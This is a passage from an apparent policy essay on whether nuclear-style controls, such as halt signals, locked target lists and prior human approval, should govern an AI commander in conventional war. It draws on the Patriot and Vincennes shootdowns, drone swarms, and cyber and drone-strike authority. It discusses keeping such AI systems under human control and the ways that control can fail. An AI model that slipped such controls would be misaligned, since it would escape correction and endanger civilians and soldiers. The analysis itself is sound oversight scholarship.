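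The harm from a shared fault depends greatly on whether there is time to correct it. If the 10,000 bad decisions came one after another, and somebody noticed the pattern after a hundred and stopped every copy, 1,000 people would die instead of 100,000, and expected deaths would fall from 10 to 0.1. If the units all attacked in the same minute, nobody would have time to stop them. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when one action leads directly to the next, with little time for a person to step in, and Horowitz and colleagues warn that automation tends to increase this coupling. An army worried about shared faults would get more from staggered attacks and a quick way to halt every copy than from a code for each gun. It would also have to guard the halt signal closely, since an enemy who could send it would disarm the whole force.

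### From a conventional strike to a nuclear war

A mistaken conventional attack on a nuclear-armed enemy may also lead to far more harm than the weapon itself causes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unauthorised attack has a one in a million chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 10 million people. That adds 10 expected deaths to the 10 that the attack causes directly, so the expected total for the 10,000 decisions doubles to 20.

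| Invented case | Expected deaths | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One nuclear decision | 1,000 | 10 million deaths (1 in 10,000) |
| 10,000 conventional decisions, independent errors | 10 | 70 or more deaths (about 1 in 12,000) |
| 10,000 conventional decisions, one shared fault | 10 | 100,000 deaths (1 in 10,000) |
| Independent errors that might start a nuclear war | 20 | 10 million deaths (about 1 in a million) |

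The conventional force is still fifty times less dangerous than the nuclear decision. The two would be equally dangerous if each unauthorised attack had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing escalation. Nobody knows the true chance, but several scholars have explained why it might be well above zero.

Barry Posen (1982) warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* that a major conventional war could drive leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992), based on the military competition in Europe in the 1980s, argued that ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air could create pressure for nuclear use even if there was no accident and nobody wanted it.

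Press describes how this might happen today. Nearly every major American operation since 1991 has begun with air and missile attacks on radars, military communications and leaders. Many nuclear-armed states run conventional and nuclear command through the same systems, so these attacks could damage both. Even where the systems are separate, intelligence officers may misidentify a site, or damage to one network may spread to the other. The leaders the Americans try to kill may also control the nuclear weapons. Even if the attacks only slow the leaders' communications, the delay can look like the first stage of a disarming nuclear strike, which might well begin the same way.

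Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, points out that conventional weapons increasingly threaten command and warning systems in space or far from the fighting, and that many of these systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. He identifies two new routes to escalation. In "misinterpreted warning", a state takes an attack made for conventional reasons as preparation for a nuclear attack. In the "damage-limitation window", a state fears that it will soon lose the means to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and acts while it still can.

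But commanders order most of the attacks that worry Posen, Press and Acton. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something escalatory that it didn't mean to do, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without realising that it has crossed the enemy's red line. Negative control helps only with accidental escalation, because it does not test whether an order is wise. An AI commander ordered to destroy the enemy's radars could start a nuclear war by obeying, if one of those radars is also used to detect nuclear missiles. The escalation literature therefore gives stronger support for choosing targets carefully than for nuclear-style safeguards against disobedience.

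The risk of escalation does support such safeguards for a small set of decisions. The invented example spread that risk evenly, but a stray attack on a truck is surely less likely to start a nuclear war than a stray attack on a command bunker. If all the escalation risk came from 10 of the 10,000 decisions, each of those ten would carry about one expected death, a thousand times as much as any other decision. A human who approved only those ten would remove half the expected deaths and leave the other 9,990 decisions as fast as before. An army could do this by barring the AI commander from attacking a list of sites unless a senior officer releases them, which would apply a nuclear-style lock to a small part of a conventional battle.

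A lock protects only the sites that someone has listed, and the list is difficult to write. If nuclear and conventional command share cables and bunkers, the army drawing up the list may not know which sites matter, although the enemy does. Horowitz and colleagues worry that an autonomous weapon might strike part of a regional command system that also connects to nuclear forces, or that an autonomous cyber tool might accidentally enter a sensitive network.

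AI in conventional forces could also lead an adversary to loosen its control of nuclear weapons. Some analysts expect AI to help find mobile missiles and missile submarines. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that it will do so reliably enough for a disarming attack. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited endurance, and an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine at nearly the same time. But the researchers also say that a state might believe the threat anyway and respond by raising its alert level or letting junior commanders launch. Safeguards on the AI system would not prevent that response, which could come even if the system were never used in an attack.

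History gives some reason for calm. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and say that military accidents have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), from the Dutch institute Clingendael, called the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation over Ukraine serious and underrated, partly because Russia's command systems were deteriorating and under attack. Heavy fighting since then has not led to nuclear use. But one war cannot show how large the risk was, because nuclear use would be unlikely whether the chance was one in a million or one in a thousand. Press thinks it would be surprising if a major war in Korea did not go nuclear. That judgment is about the whole war, and a single unauthorised strike might add little to an already high risk. Such a strike would probably make more difference in a limited conflict that both sides were trying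 to keep small.

### What the numbers leave out

The example gives nuclear and conventional decisions the same chance of error. In practice, the chance of nuclear error is low partly because of the controls, so that low chance can't explain why states introduced them. The example also counts only the harm from acting without authority, leaving out the soldiers who die because a system waited and the wars that a reliable nuclear threat may prevent.

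Comparing expected deaths also ignores that people can learn more safely from conventional failures than from nuclear ones. Every death is irreversible, but after a bad conventional attack the army still exists, and its officers can withdraw the software, find the fault and change the rules before the next engagement. They might learn from hundreds of small failures in a long war. A government can't improve its nuclear controls this way, because the first failure may destroy the institutions that would have learned from it. This supports stricter rules for nuclear weapons even if the invented numbers gave equal expected deaths. The case for looser conventional rules therefore depends on somebody looking for failures and being able to stop the system when they find one.

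The numbers also do not include the belief that nuclear use is wrong in itself, which could keep controls strict even on a small warhead with few people nearby.

### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

The scale argument would fail for any conventional weapons that could do as much harm as nuclear ones. Some researchers think large drone swarms could. In 2017 the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released *Slaughterbots*, a film in which tiny drones recognise and kill people on their own. Russell argued that such weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can launch as many as he likes. Bomber fleets also killed civilians on a mass scale in Dresden and Tokyo, but they needed thousands of aircrew, a limit that autonomous drones would remove.

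Kallenborn turned this into a formal argument about armed, fully autonomous swarms, in which the drones choose both their targets and their movements. He considers three criteria that might separate weapons of mass destruction from other weapons. The first is the amount of harm. A swarm could pass any threshold because a state can always add more drones. The second is the moral criterion that these weapons kill soldiers and civilians alike. Kallenborn thinks autonomous swarms will do the same for the near future, because telling a rifle from a rake is hard in bad weather, and even a man with a rifle may be a farmer. The third is the way the weapon kills, such as by disease or radiation. Swarms don't meet this criterion, since they use ordinary bombs and bullets, but he considers the first two sufficient to classify them as weapons of mass destruction.

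Paul Scharre, a coauthor of *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, rejected the film's argument in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He later pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that very small drones are fragile, and that a friend of his had shot one down with a rifle. He argued that if states built millions of them for mass killing, other states would urgently develop defences. Jack Watling, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, suspects in RUSI's *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?* that armed forces would hold back from swarms that hunt individuals in a city more because of the expense than the ethics.

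Kallenborn accepts much of this. He says swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and would make a poor strategic deterrent because so many defences exist. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the victims. Scharre's objections are strongest where a state has time and money to prepare, while Kallenborn considers swarms most effective against undefended people. Neither had much evidence from combat. Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* identifies Israel's use of a swarm in May 2021 as the first by any state in battle. The war in Ukraine has since shown that cheap drones can kill many people, but over years and a few at a time, which is closer to the 10,000 small decisions than to a single catastrophe.

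Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would not by itself bring nuclear-style control. Kallenborn notes that the treaties on the seabed and outer space would then apply to swarms, but those treaties restrict where states may place such weapons, not who must approve their use. In an article for the Modern War Institute, though, he suggests two controls that closely resemble nuclear practice. States could require swarm operators to prove their identity, and they could send permission to fire through a system with no connection to other networks.

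These controls would also be fairly easy to apply to a swarm. Kallenborn considers it infeasible to assign an operator to each attack drone in a very large swarm, but a government could require approval to launch the whole swarm. A swarm waiting in its containers is dormant and countable, much like a missile in a silo, and somebody has to release it. When an AI commander is already directing drones, guns and infantry along a river, there is no single launch to approve before the harm begins.

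## Does conventional battle move too fast for prior human authorisation?

Some conventional weapons must fire within seconds, too fast for an officer to approve each shot. Armed forces accepted this decades ago for missile defence. Most of a commander's decisions allow far more time, and human approval of those is possible, though it has drawbacks. The argument from speed is therefore much stronger for software that shoots down missiles than for an AI commander. Even for missile defence, the American record shows that permission given in advance can go badly wrong.

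### Seconds, minutes and days

Incoming missiles leave the least time for authorisation. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the interception of a ballistic missile as too complex and too brief for a person to take part in directly. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years working on Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. If ten missiles arrive in the same minute, an officer who must approve each shot has only six seconds for each one.

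A strike on a target that moves or hides usually allows minutes for a decision. After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon, to hunt missile launchers whose crews fired and then drove away. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), it could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought it too likely to attack the wrong target. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have raised the price and given the enemy something new to attack. Human approval was feasible here, and the Pentagon gave up a useful weapon rather than field it without that approval.

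Directing a campaign takes hours or days, so a staff can read a plan, argue about it and change it before anyone moves. The difficulty at this pace is the number of decisions. If an AI commander makes 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour night and an officer needs one minute to approve each, approving them all takes about 167 hours of work, or 21 officers working all night without a break. An army could find 21 officers, but they would probably stop reading the orders carefully well before the night ended.

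An AI commander would make decisions at all three speeds. The one at the river might have seconds to shoot down an incoming drone, minutes to hit a moving bridge-layer and hours to decide where to keep its reserve. A government can delegate the first decision without delegating the other two.

### How air defenders get permission in advance

In an American campaign, one officer holds the authority to engage aircraft and missiles across the whole theatre and can pass it down. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, recommends delegating this authority "to the lowest practical level" that the rules of engagement allow. One of the tools for doing so is the weapons control status, which a commander declares for a particular area and time:

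- Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile.
- Under weapons free, it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.

The main difference between tight and free is that crews may fire on an unidentified aircraft only under free. Commanders can also keep the decision to shoot at aircraft at a high level while letting a battery decide about ballistic missiles, which leave less time to decide. If they anticipate a mistake, they can order a unit to hold fire, and the crew must then try to stop even missiles already in flight.

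Setting a weapons control status is predelegation, like Eisenhower's instructions for nuclear air-defence weapons, but a commander can tighten or loosen it as the battle changes. Its one large gap is that the right of self-defence applies under every status, so a crew that wrongly believes it is under attack may fire even under weapons hold.

Automatic modes go further by letting software fire within the permission a human has given. Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles. Michael Horowitz, who cowrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that an operator facing too many missiles can switch on an algorithm that picks targets and shoots at them. Aegis, the US Navy system that uses missiles to defend ships, has an automatic mode for the same reason. CNAS notes that the Aegis crew can quickly take back control,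 which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Horowitz said that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

Keeping the decision with a human doesn't guarantee a better one. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the crew decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. The display didn't show how fast altitude was changing, although an engineer with combat experience had pressed his boss to include this, so operators had to compare readings and work it out themselves. By one reconstruction, the computer had also, without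 alerting anyone, reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier.

Four minutes was long enough for a human to decide, but too short for the crew to check the decision with the displays they had. CNAS cites the shootdown as a case that better automation might have prevented.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Their assigned task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

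Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for defending the United States against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when shooting at the wrong object was a minor worry. Patriot works lower down, in skies full of aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was to leave automatic mode off. Crews turned it on in 1991 because Iraqi Scud missiles left them too little time, and the mode's apparent success made the Army trust it. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

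*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) reconstructs the first shootdown, which happened before dawn on 23 March 2003. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and its flight path matched the profile that Patriot's software used for anti-radiation missiles. The profile was very broad because the programmers had based it on missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

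They could check very little. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with a code, but got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault its aircrew did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of who was flying where.

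The Ministry of Defence says that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement, but the difference matters because a minute might be long enough to radio the next battery, while ten seconds would be too short. Either way, the crew followed their rules of engagement and their training, which was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Weapons hold would also have permitted the shot, because they believed they were firing in self-defence.

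US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors. People had settled several of the others before the Tornado appeared on the screen, including the broad missile profile, the crew's training and the aircraft's route home. A short inspection before the war could have found some of these problems.

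After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. About ten days later, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it.

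So the interceptor launched on a human order, but by Hawley's account the man who gave the order had not decided to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them.

Standby served as an improvised lock on the Patriot missiles. A nuclear crew unlocks a weapon and launches it in two separate steps. The Patriot commanders had combined these steps, so the missile fired on the order that should have begun the second look.

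### What the Army and Air Force changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled when Patriot units could fire, barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

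After losing two aircraft, an armed force at war insisted on prior approval where there was least time for it. This is good evidence that conventional forces can develop something like the nuclear preference for restraint. But keeping the rule did no harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Nobody knows whether the Air Force would have kept it through a week of heavy attacks.

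The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic system made sense against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With around 60 Patriot units, there were possibly millions of occasions when one observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The board wanted operators to have more control and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed poorly in many exercises.

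*Machine Failing* traces such neglect to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors heard from Patriot's future operators only near the end of development, when changing the design was too expensive. Pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to them. During the same war, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft.

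The Army's board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley, called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army then tried a larger coordination centre at battalion headquarters, because it no longer trusted two people in a van to run the engagement alone. In the 2006 trial, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent. Crews now learn to question the software's classifications. But Hawley found in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened their training much, and that it still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. A rule requiring human approval would not change that if the human has no way to find out that the machine is wrong.

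### Would a slower commander lose?

The speed argument for an AI commander is that a general can't safely wait for human decisions unless his enemy waits too. Suppose both armies at the river have the same drones and guns. In one army, an officer takes five minutes to answer a report that the enemy is assembling a bridge. In the other, software moves units ten seconds after each report. The software can change its plan thirty times while the officer considers one decision, and the bridge may be somewhere else by the time his order arrives.

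New weapons may also force commanders to make some of their slower decisions faster. CNAS expects weapons that share information and coordinate their attacks after launch, partly to overwhelm defences. A defender would have less time to decide which unit should shoot at what if the incoming salvo could reorganise itself in flight. This is the best reason to think that delegation will spread from missile defence to directing whole units.

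But all thirty changes may serve a bad aim. Software can estimate in a second how much destroying the air-defence site beyond the highway would help to hold the river. Whether holding the river is worth risking a wider war depends on what the government wants, which more data does not settle. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who study AI and military power, distinguish prediction, which software makes easier, from judgment about what matters. Anthony King has also argued that faster data doesn't make judgment about aims easier, as have Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen. Decisions about aims are few, so a commander could make them himself without slowing the drones much.

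A commander can also make many decisions before the battle. The American CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, sat on the deep ocean floor and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine, without anyone approving the attack at that moment. CNAS considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because civilians had nothing at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The officers who chose the location had already made most of the judgments needed to approve an attack.

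A supporter of AI command could fairly reply that this is still delegation, since the AI commander at the river also works under conditions that a human set in advance. But those conditions are less reliable there than they are for a mine that listens only for submarines in the deep sea, where little unexpected happens. At a river crossing there may be refugees, a captured ambulance or a ceasefire that began an hour ago. Advance authorisation can therefore replace approval in the moment if the human commander can describe the permitted targets precisely and little will change before the permission expires. Otherwise, the commander has to shorten the time limit or narrow the area.

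### Jamming is a separate reason to delegate

People often cite both speed and jamming as arguments for autonomy, but the two problems need different remedies. Speed leaves a human too little time to answer a request for authorisation, while jamming prevents the request from reaching them.

The recent evidence on jamming comes from Ukraine. Horowitz told Schneider that Russian forces constantly jammed the radio links of Ukrainian one-way attack drones. The Ukrainians tried connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cables several kilometres long, which are immune to radio jamming but can be cut. They also built drones with what he calls last-mile autonomy, meaning that if the link fails in the last kilometre, the drone continues on its own towards a target of a type it is allowed to hit. Horowitz is an outside expert describing a trend, so his account does not show how often these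 drones attack the wrong target.

The cable fully restores human control while it is intact, but a cable could not do the same for an officer who has six seconds to approve a shot. Last-mile autonomy also delegates very little, because a pilot has flown the drone almost to its target before the software takes over.

Jamming is a much weaker argument for an AI commander than for an autonomous weapon. If the AI commander runs on computers at brigade headquarters, jamming cuts it off from the drones just as it would a human colonel there, and the drones need some autonomy in either case. The argument works only if the army places the AI commander with forward units, where it can't reliably contact a human superior, and even then it supports delegating authority to the AI only while the link is down.

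### Nuclear leaders are short of time too

An American president might have had half an hour or much less to respond to a Soviet attack, yet several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep a human in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. If short deadlines forced states to hand decisions to machines, nuclear launch should have been among the first decisions they handed over.

Time pressure did loosen nuclear control, as the predelegation of air-defence weapons shows. But that authority went to officers, and even Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, was reportedly only semi-automated. States have also reduced their need for speed. A submarine that an enemy can't find does not have to fire before the first warheads land, so its government can wait for better information. Conventional forces can similarly gain time by placing radars further forward, spreading out their units so that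 one hit matters less, or defending a base with several layers of weapons so that the first layer need not fire at everything.

These measures have limits, and the nuclear comparison applies to only part of conventional war. It shows that states can keep a human in decisions that take minutes. It provides little evidence that they can do so when a ship has a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, because no president has to approve a nuclear launch that quickly.

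### Waiting and error

The 2003 figures allow a rough comparison between the harm from waiting and the harm from error. Suppose human approval would have prevented both Patriot shootdowns and saved three lives. It would also have delayed the response to nine real missiles, and some might have got through. In the worst recent case, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991, Patriot failed to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* attributes that failure to a software timing error, for which engineers had already written a correction.

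If each missile that got through killed 28 people, requiring approval would cause more deaths than it prevented once approval came too late for more than about one missile in 84. If each killed one person on average, the threshold would be one in three. The calculation leaves out a great deal, including the risk of chemical warheads, which worried the coalition, and the effect on pilots of fearing their own side's missiles. Even at the same missile speed, the acceptable rate of late approvals varies almost thirtyfold with the assumed number of deaths per missile.

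The balance can also change during one war. A Patriot commander who expects fifty missiles tonight and has no friendly aircraft nearby has good reason to use automatic mode. If the attacks stop and hundreds of friendly aircraft fly over each day, he should turn it off. For an AI commander choosing where to send a brigade, waiting ten minutes will often do little harm, and a wrong choice could put thousands of people in danger.

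## Have such controls been applied to anything other than nuclear weapons?

The United States extended one nuclear control almost unchanged to chemical and biological agents. It also required the president's approval for many cyber operations and drone strikes, then delegated much of that authority again. Some other governments keep tight control of their conventional armies because they fear their own officers. Outside the nuclear field, however, tight control has mostly depended on who was in office or whom the ruler feared, and leaders have found it easy to reverse.

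### From warheads to germs and nerve agents

The Department of Defense screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program, which combines a security investigation with medical and psychological checks. The checks continue after a person starts work. Supervisors watch for marked changes in behaviour, at home as well as on duty, and can withdraw access temporarily or permanently. Under the rules, losing access is not a punishment, so a supervisor can take someone off duty over a new prescription without accusing them of anything.

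The department began the programme for nuclear weapons during the Cold War and later extended it to people with access to chemical and biological agents. This is the clearest case of transfer, since both the name and the method carried over, but it is a narrow one. Like a warhead, a small stock of nerve agent or anthrax can kill a great many people and spends most of its time in storage. The department extended the programme to these other means of mass killing but not to conventional forces, so an artillery crew needs no such certificate to fire its guns.

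The programme also screens people rather than testing orders, so extending it did not change who could decide to use a weapon. The nearest equivalent for an AI commander would be continuous checks on the few engineers who can alter its software. An army could adopt those checks and still let the software choose every target.

### Comparing nuclear and cyber predelegation

In a 2017 chapter, Feaver and Geers compared nuclear and cyber operations. They describe nuclear control as a trilemma because, besides "always" and "never", American leaders demanded far closer civilian control over nuclear weapons than over any other arms. Predelegation helps with "always" but weakens both "never" and civilian control. An officer who may lawfully order a launch when the president can't be reached must have everything needed to give that order, so the people below him can't tell a lawful order from a rogue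 one.

They find three similarities between the nuclear and cyber cases, beginning with speed. Malicious code moves faster than a missile and has often done its damage before a commander sees any evidence of it. They conclude that predelegating authority to an officer may be too slow for defending a network, and that some automatic response is inevitable. But an attack on someone else's network can take months or years to prepare, which leaves plenty of time to ask permission. Cyber defence therefore has to be very fast, like missile defence, while decisions about cyber attack can be much slower, like campaign planning.

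Surprise attacks are a danger in both nuclear and cyber conflict. Nuclear planners feared an attack without warning, and the best hackers exploit flaws that only they know about. Antivirus companies were collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day. Nobody can write precise conditions for attacks that nobody has imagined, so Feaver and Geers expect cyber permissions to be looser than nuclear ones.

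The remaining similarity is that both technologies are so specialised that few politicians understand them well. Feaver and Geers cite Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said a president can have a factory bombed at any time, but a sophisticated cyber attack needs months of careful preparation. They think leaders might do better to set out the results they want well before a crisis.

Cyber attacks differ from nuclear ones in attribution and impact. Investigators can trace a ballistic missile to its source, but they can often trace a cyber attack only to a hijacked computer. In 2008 the American military found malicious code on the networks of its command for the Middle East, including classified ones. It suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not prove which. It responded by banning flash drives across its forces worldwide, which did not require knowing who was responsible,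 as retaliation would have.

Cyber attacks are far less destructive than nuclear war, and their effects are often temporary. Presidents accepted the dangers of nuclear predelegation because they might otherwise have been unable to retaliate at all. Feaver and Geers saw no comparable pressure in cyber operations, and predicted that cyber commanders would find it harder than their nuclear predecessors to get authority in advance. But they thought any authority granted for defence would probably expand to include attack, because cyber weapons do less damage.

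These predictions show that low harm can be a reason for either kind of control. If an attack would do little damage, a president has less need to delegate the response, but delegating it is also less risky. American policy moved towards delegation the following year.

### From the president to the defense secretary

*U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* (Presidential Policy Directive 20), which Barack Obama issued in 2012, set the rules in force when Feaver and Geers wrote. It required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation, including spying, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". That meant loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, or serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. Almost any attack on a foreign network might cause a diplomatic row, so the requirement could cover many operations.

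The directive also predelegated some authority to the defense secretary, who could act against an imminent or continuing attack in an emergency that left no time to reach the president. He had to judge that defensive measures on the victim's own network would not suffice, keep his response to the minimum needed, intend it to be nonlethal and report to the president as soon as feasible. He could not use this authority if significant consequences were likely. Obama's predelegation was therefore narrower than Eisenhower's, which had let officers make the gravest decisions when they could not reach the president.

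Officials found the ordinary process for approving offensive cyber operations slow. The State Department and intelligence agencies vetted operations before the president gave final approval, according to The Day's *Trump gives the military more latitude to use offensive cyber tools*. Aaron Hughes, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, recalled that "there was always pushback". John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, wrote that he found the process "frozen solid".

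That year Donald Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. His administration said it had "effectively reversed those restraints", according to a briefing transcript published by the American Presidency Project. The memorandum is classified, but the Pentagon's general counsel later said it let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in PJ Media's *White House Authorizes “Offensive Operations” As Part of New Cyber Security Strategy* (2018), the military could now skip the lengthy approval process if an operation stayed below the "use of force" and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm.

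If the Post's description is complete, the main trigger removed was harm to foreign policy. The State Department's later complaints are consistent with this. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reports that the department objected to the military's power, and that the 2018 rules largely prevented the department from telling foreign governments when an operation would use private networks in their countries. Joe Biden's administration revised the memorandum in 2022 so that the White House would get details of planned operations well in advance and agencies could formally register objections, but the Pentagon kept most of its authority. Supporters of that authority pointed to Cyber Command's quick work against Russian operations in Ukraine.

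Congress had even less influence over the change. It waited more than 17 months to see the 2018 memorandum, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had pressed to see it, said afterward that he was more confident the necessary checks existed.

Borghard and Lonergan argued in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* (2018) that the danger of escalation was probably smaller than critics feared. A bomber can destroy many targets, but a cyber weapon for use against a dam or an air-defence system usually has to be built for that target, so a state that wants to hit back may have no suitable weapon ready. Cyber attacks also frighten people less than bombs do, and standing rules of engagement could limit the remaining risk.

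This is a reasonable defence of looser cyber rules, but it gives little support to looser rules for an AI commander. Drones and howitzers work against many targets without months of preparation, and they kill people. An enemy hit by mistake could retaliate immediately with similar weapons.

The number of operations also makes central approval difficult. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, or about 22 a day (Nextgov, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026). If the president spent 20 minutes on each, he would need more than seven hours every day. Many of the missions were presumably defensive and would never have needed his approval, but an AI commander's nightly decisions present the same difficulty.

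Political leaders can give up approval of each cyber operation and still keep the power to stop a whole class of them. In early 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, suspended Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia, as *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia* reports. The order did not cover the CIA or the National Security Agency.

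The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) went further in August by creating a programme for private companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The government must vet the companies, and two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation. A company needs written approval before it acts. The directors coordinate, which loosely resembles the two-person rule, but each approves operations by their own department's personnel. If a company finds it has exceeded its permission, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop and report at once.

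The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Obama's directive and the Post's account of the 2018 rules include a similar limit. Over fourteen years, authority over less harmful operations moved from the president to the defense secretary and, for operations against crime, to two officials supervising contractors. The public record shows no comparable delegation of cyber operations likely to kill. This is good evidence that the scale of harm matters, but the threshold is far below nuclear war. A single likely death is enough, so almost every attack by an AI commander would cross it.

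### The same drones under changing rules

In American practice, whether a decision to strike goes to the president depends on place and politics as well as on whether the strike is likely to kill someone. Presidents don't approve every artillery strike, but they have sometimes insisted on approving drone attacks outside recognised war zones that a much more junior officer could have ordered in a war.

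In 2011 and 2012, a planned strike in Yemen or Somalia needed approval from seven decision makers, including the president. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes the procedure, drawing on a classified study that The Intercept obtained. Planners needed two independent kinds of intelligence confirming that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group, and no contradictory intelligence. They also had to expect minimal civilian casualties. The regional commander and the host country were among those who had to agree, and a single refusal stopped the strike.

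Suppose, for illustration, that any of seven people can veto a strike, and that each independently catches 30% of bad strikes and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. Together they stop about 92% of the bad strikes but also about 30% of the good ones. The always/never dilemma therefore also arises with non-nuclear strikes. The vetoes offer less protection if all seven people rely on the same mistaken report.

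Obama introduced formal safeguards on lethal force against terror groups in 2013, and Trump relaxed them in his first term, according to the Stimson Center's *Redraw the Limits on Lethal Force Against Terror Groups*. In *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill*, the ACLU interprets Trump's rules as giving agency heads the main responsibility for proposing and carrying out strikes. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, opposed the strike programme under both presidents.

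Biden tightened the rules again in October 2022. AP reported that the president had to approve each suspected terrorist before officials added them to the target list. Kokotakis (2023), describing the partly declassified text, writes that operators needed the president's permission for strikes outside conventional war zones and "near certainty" that no civilian would be harmed. Approving a name is a different control from approving a strike, because an officer might find the listed person months later in a crowded street. The accounts agree that the president had to be involved and that the rules were stricter than Trump's.

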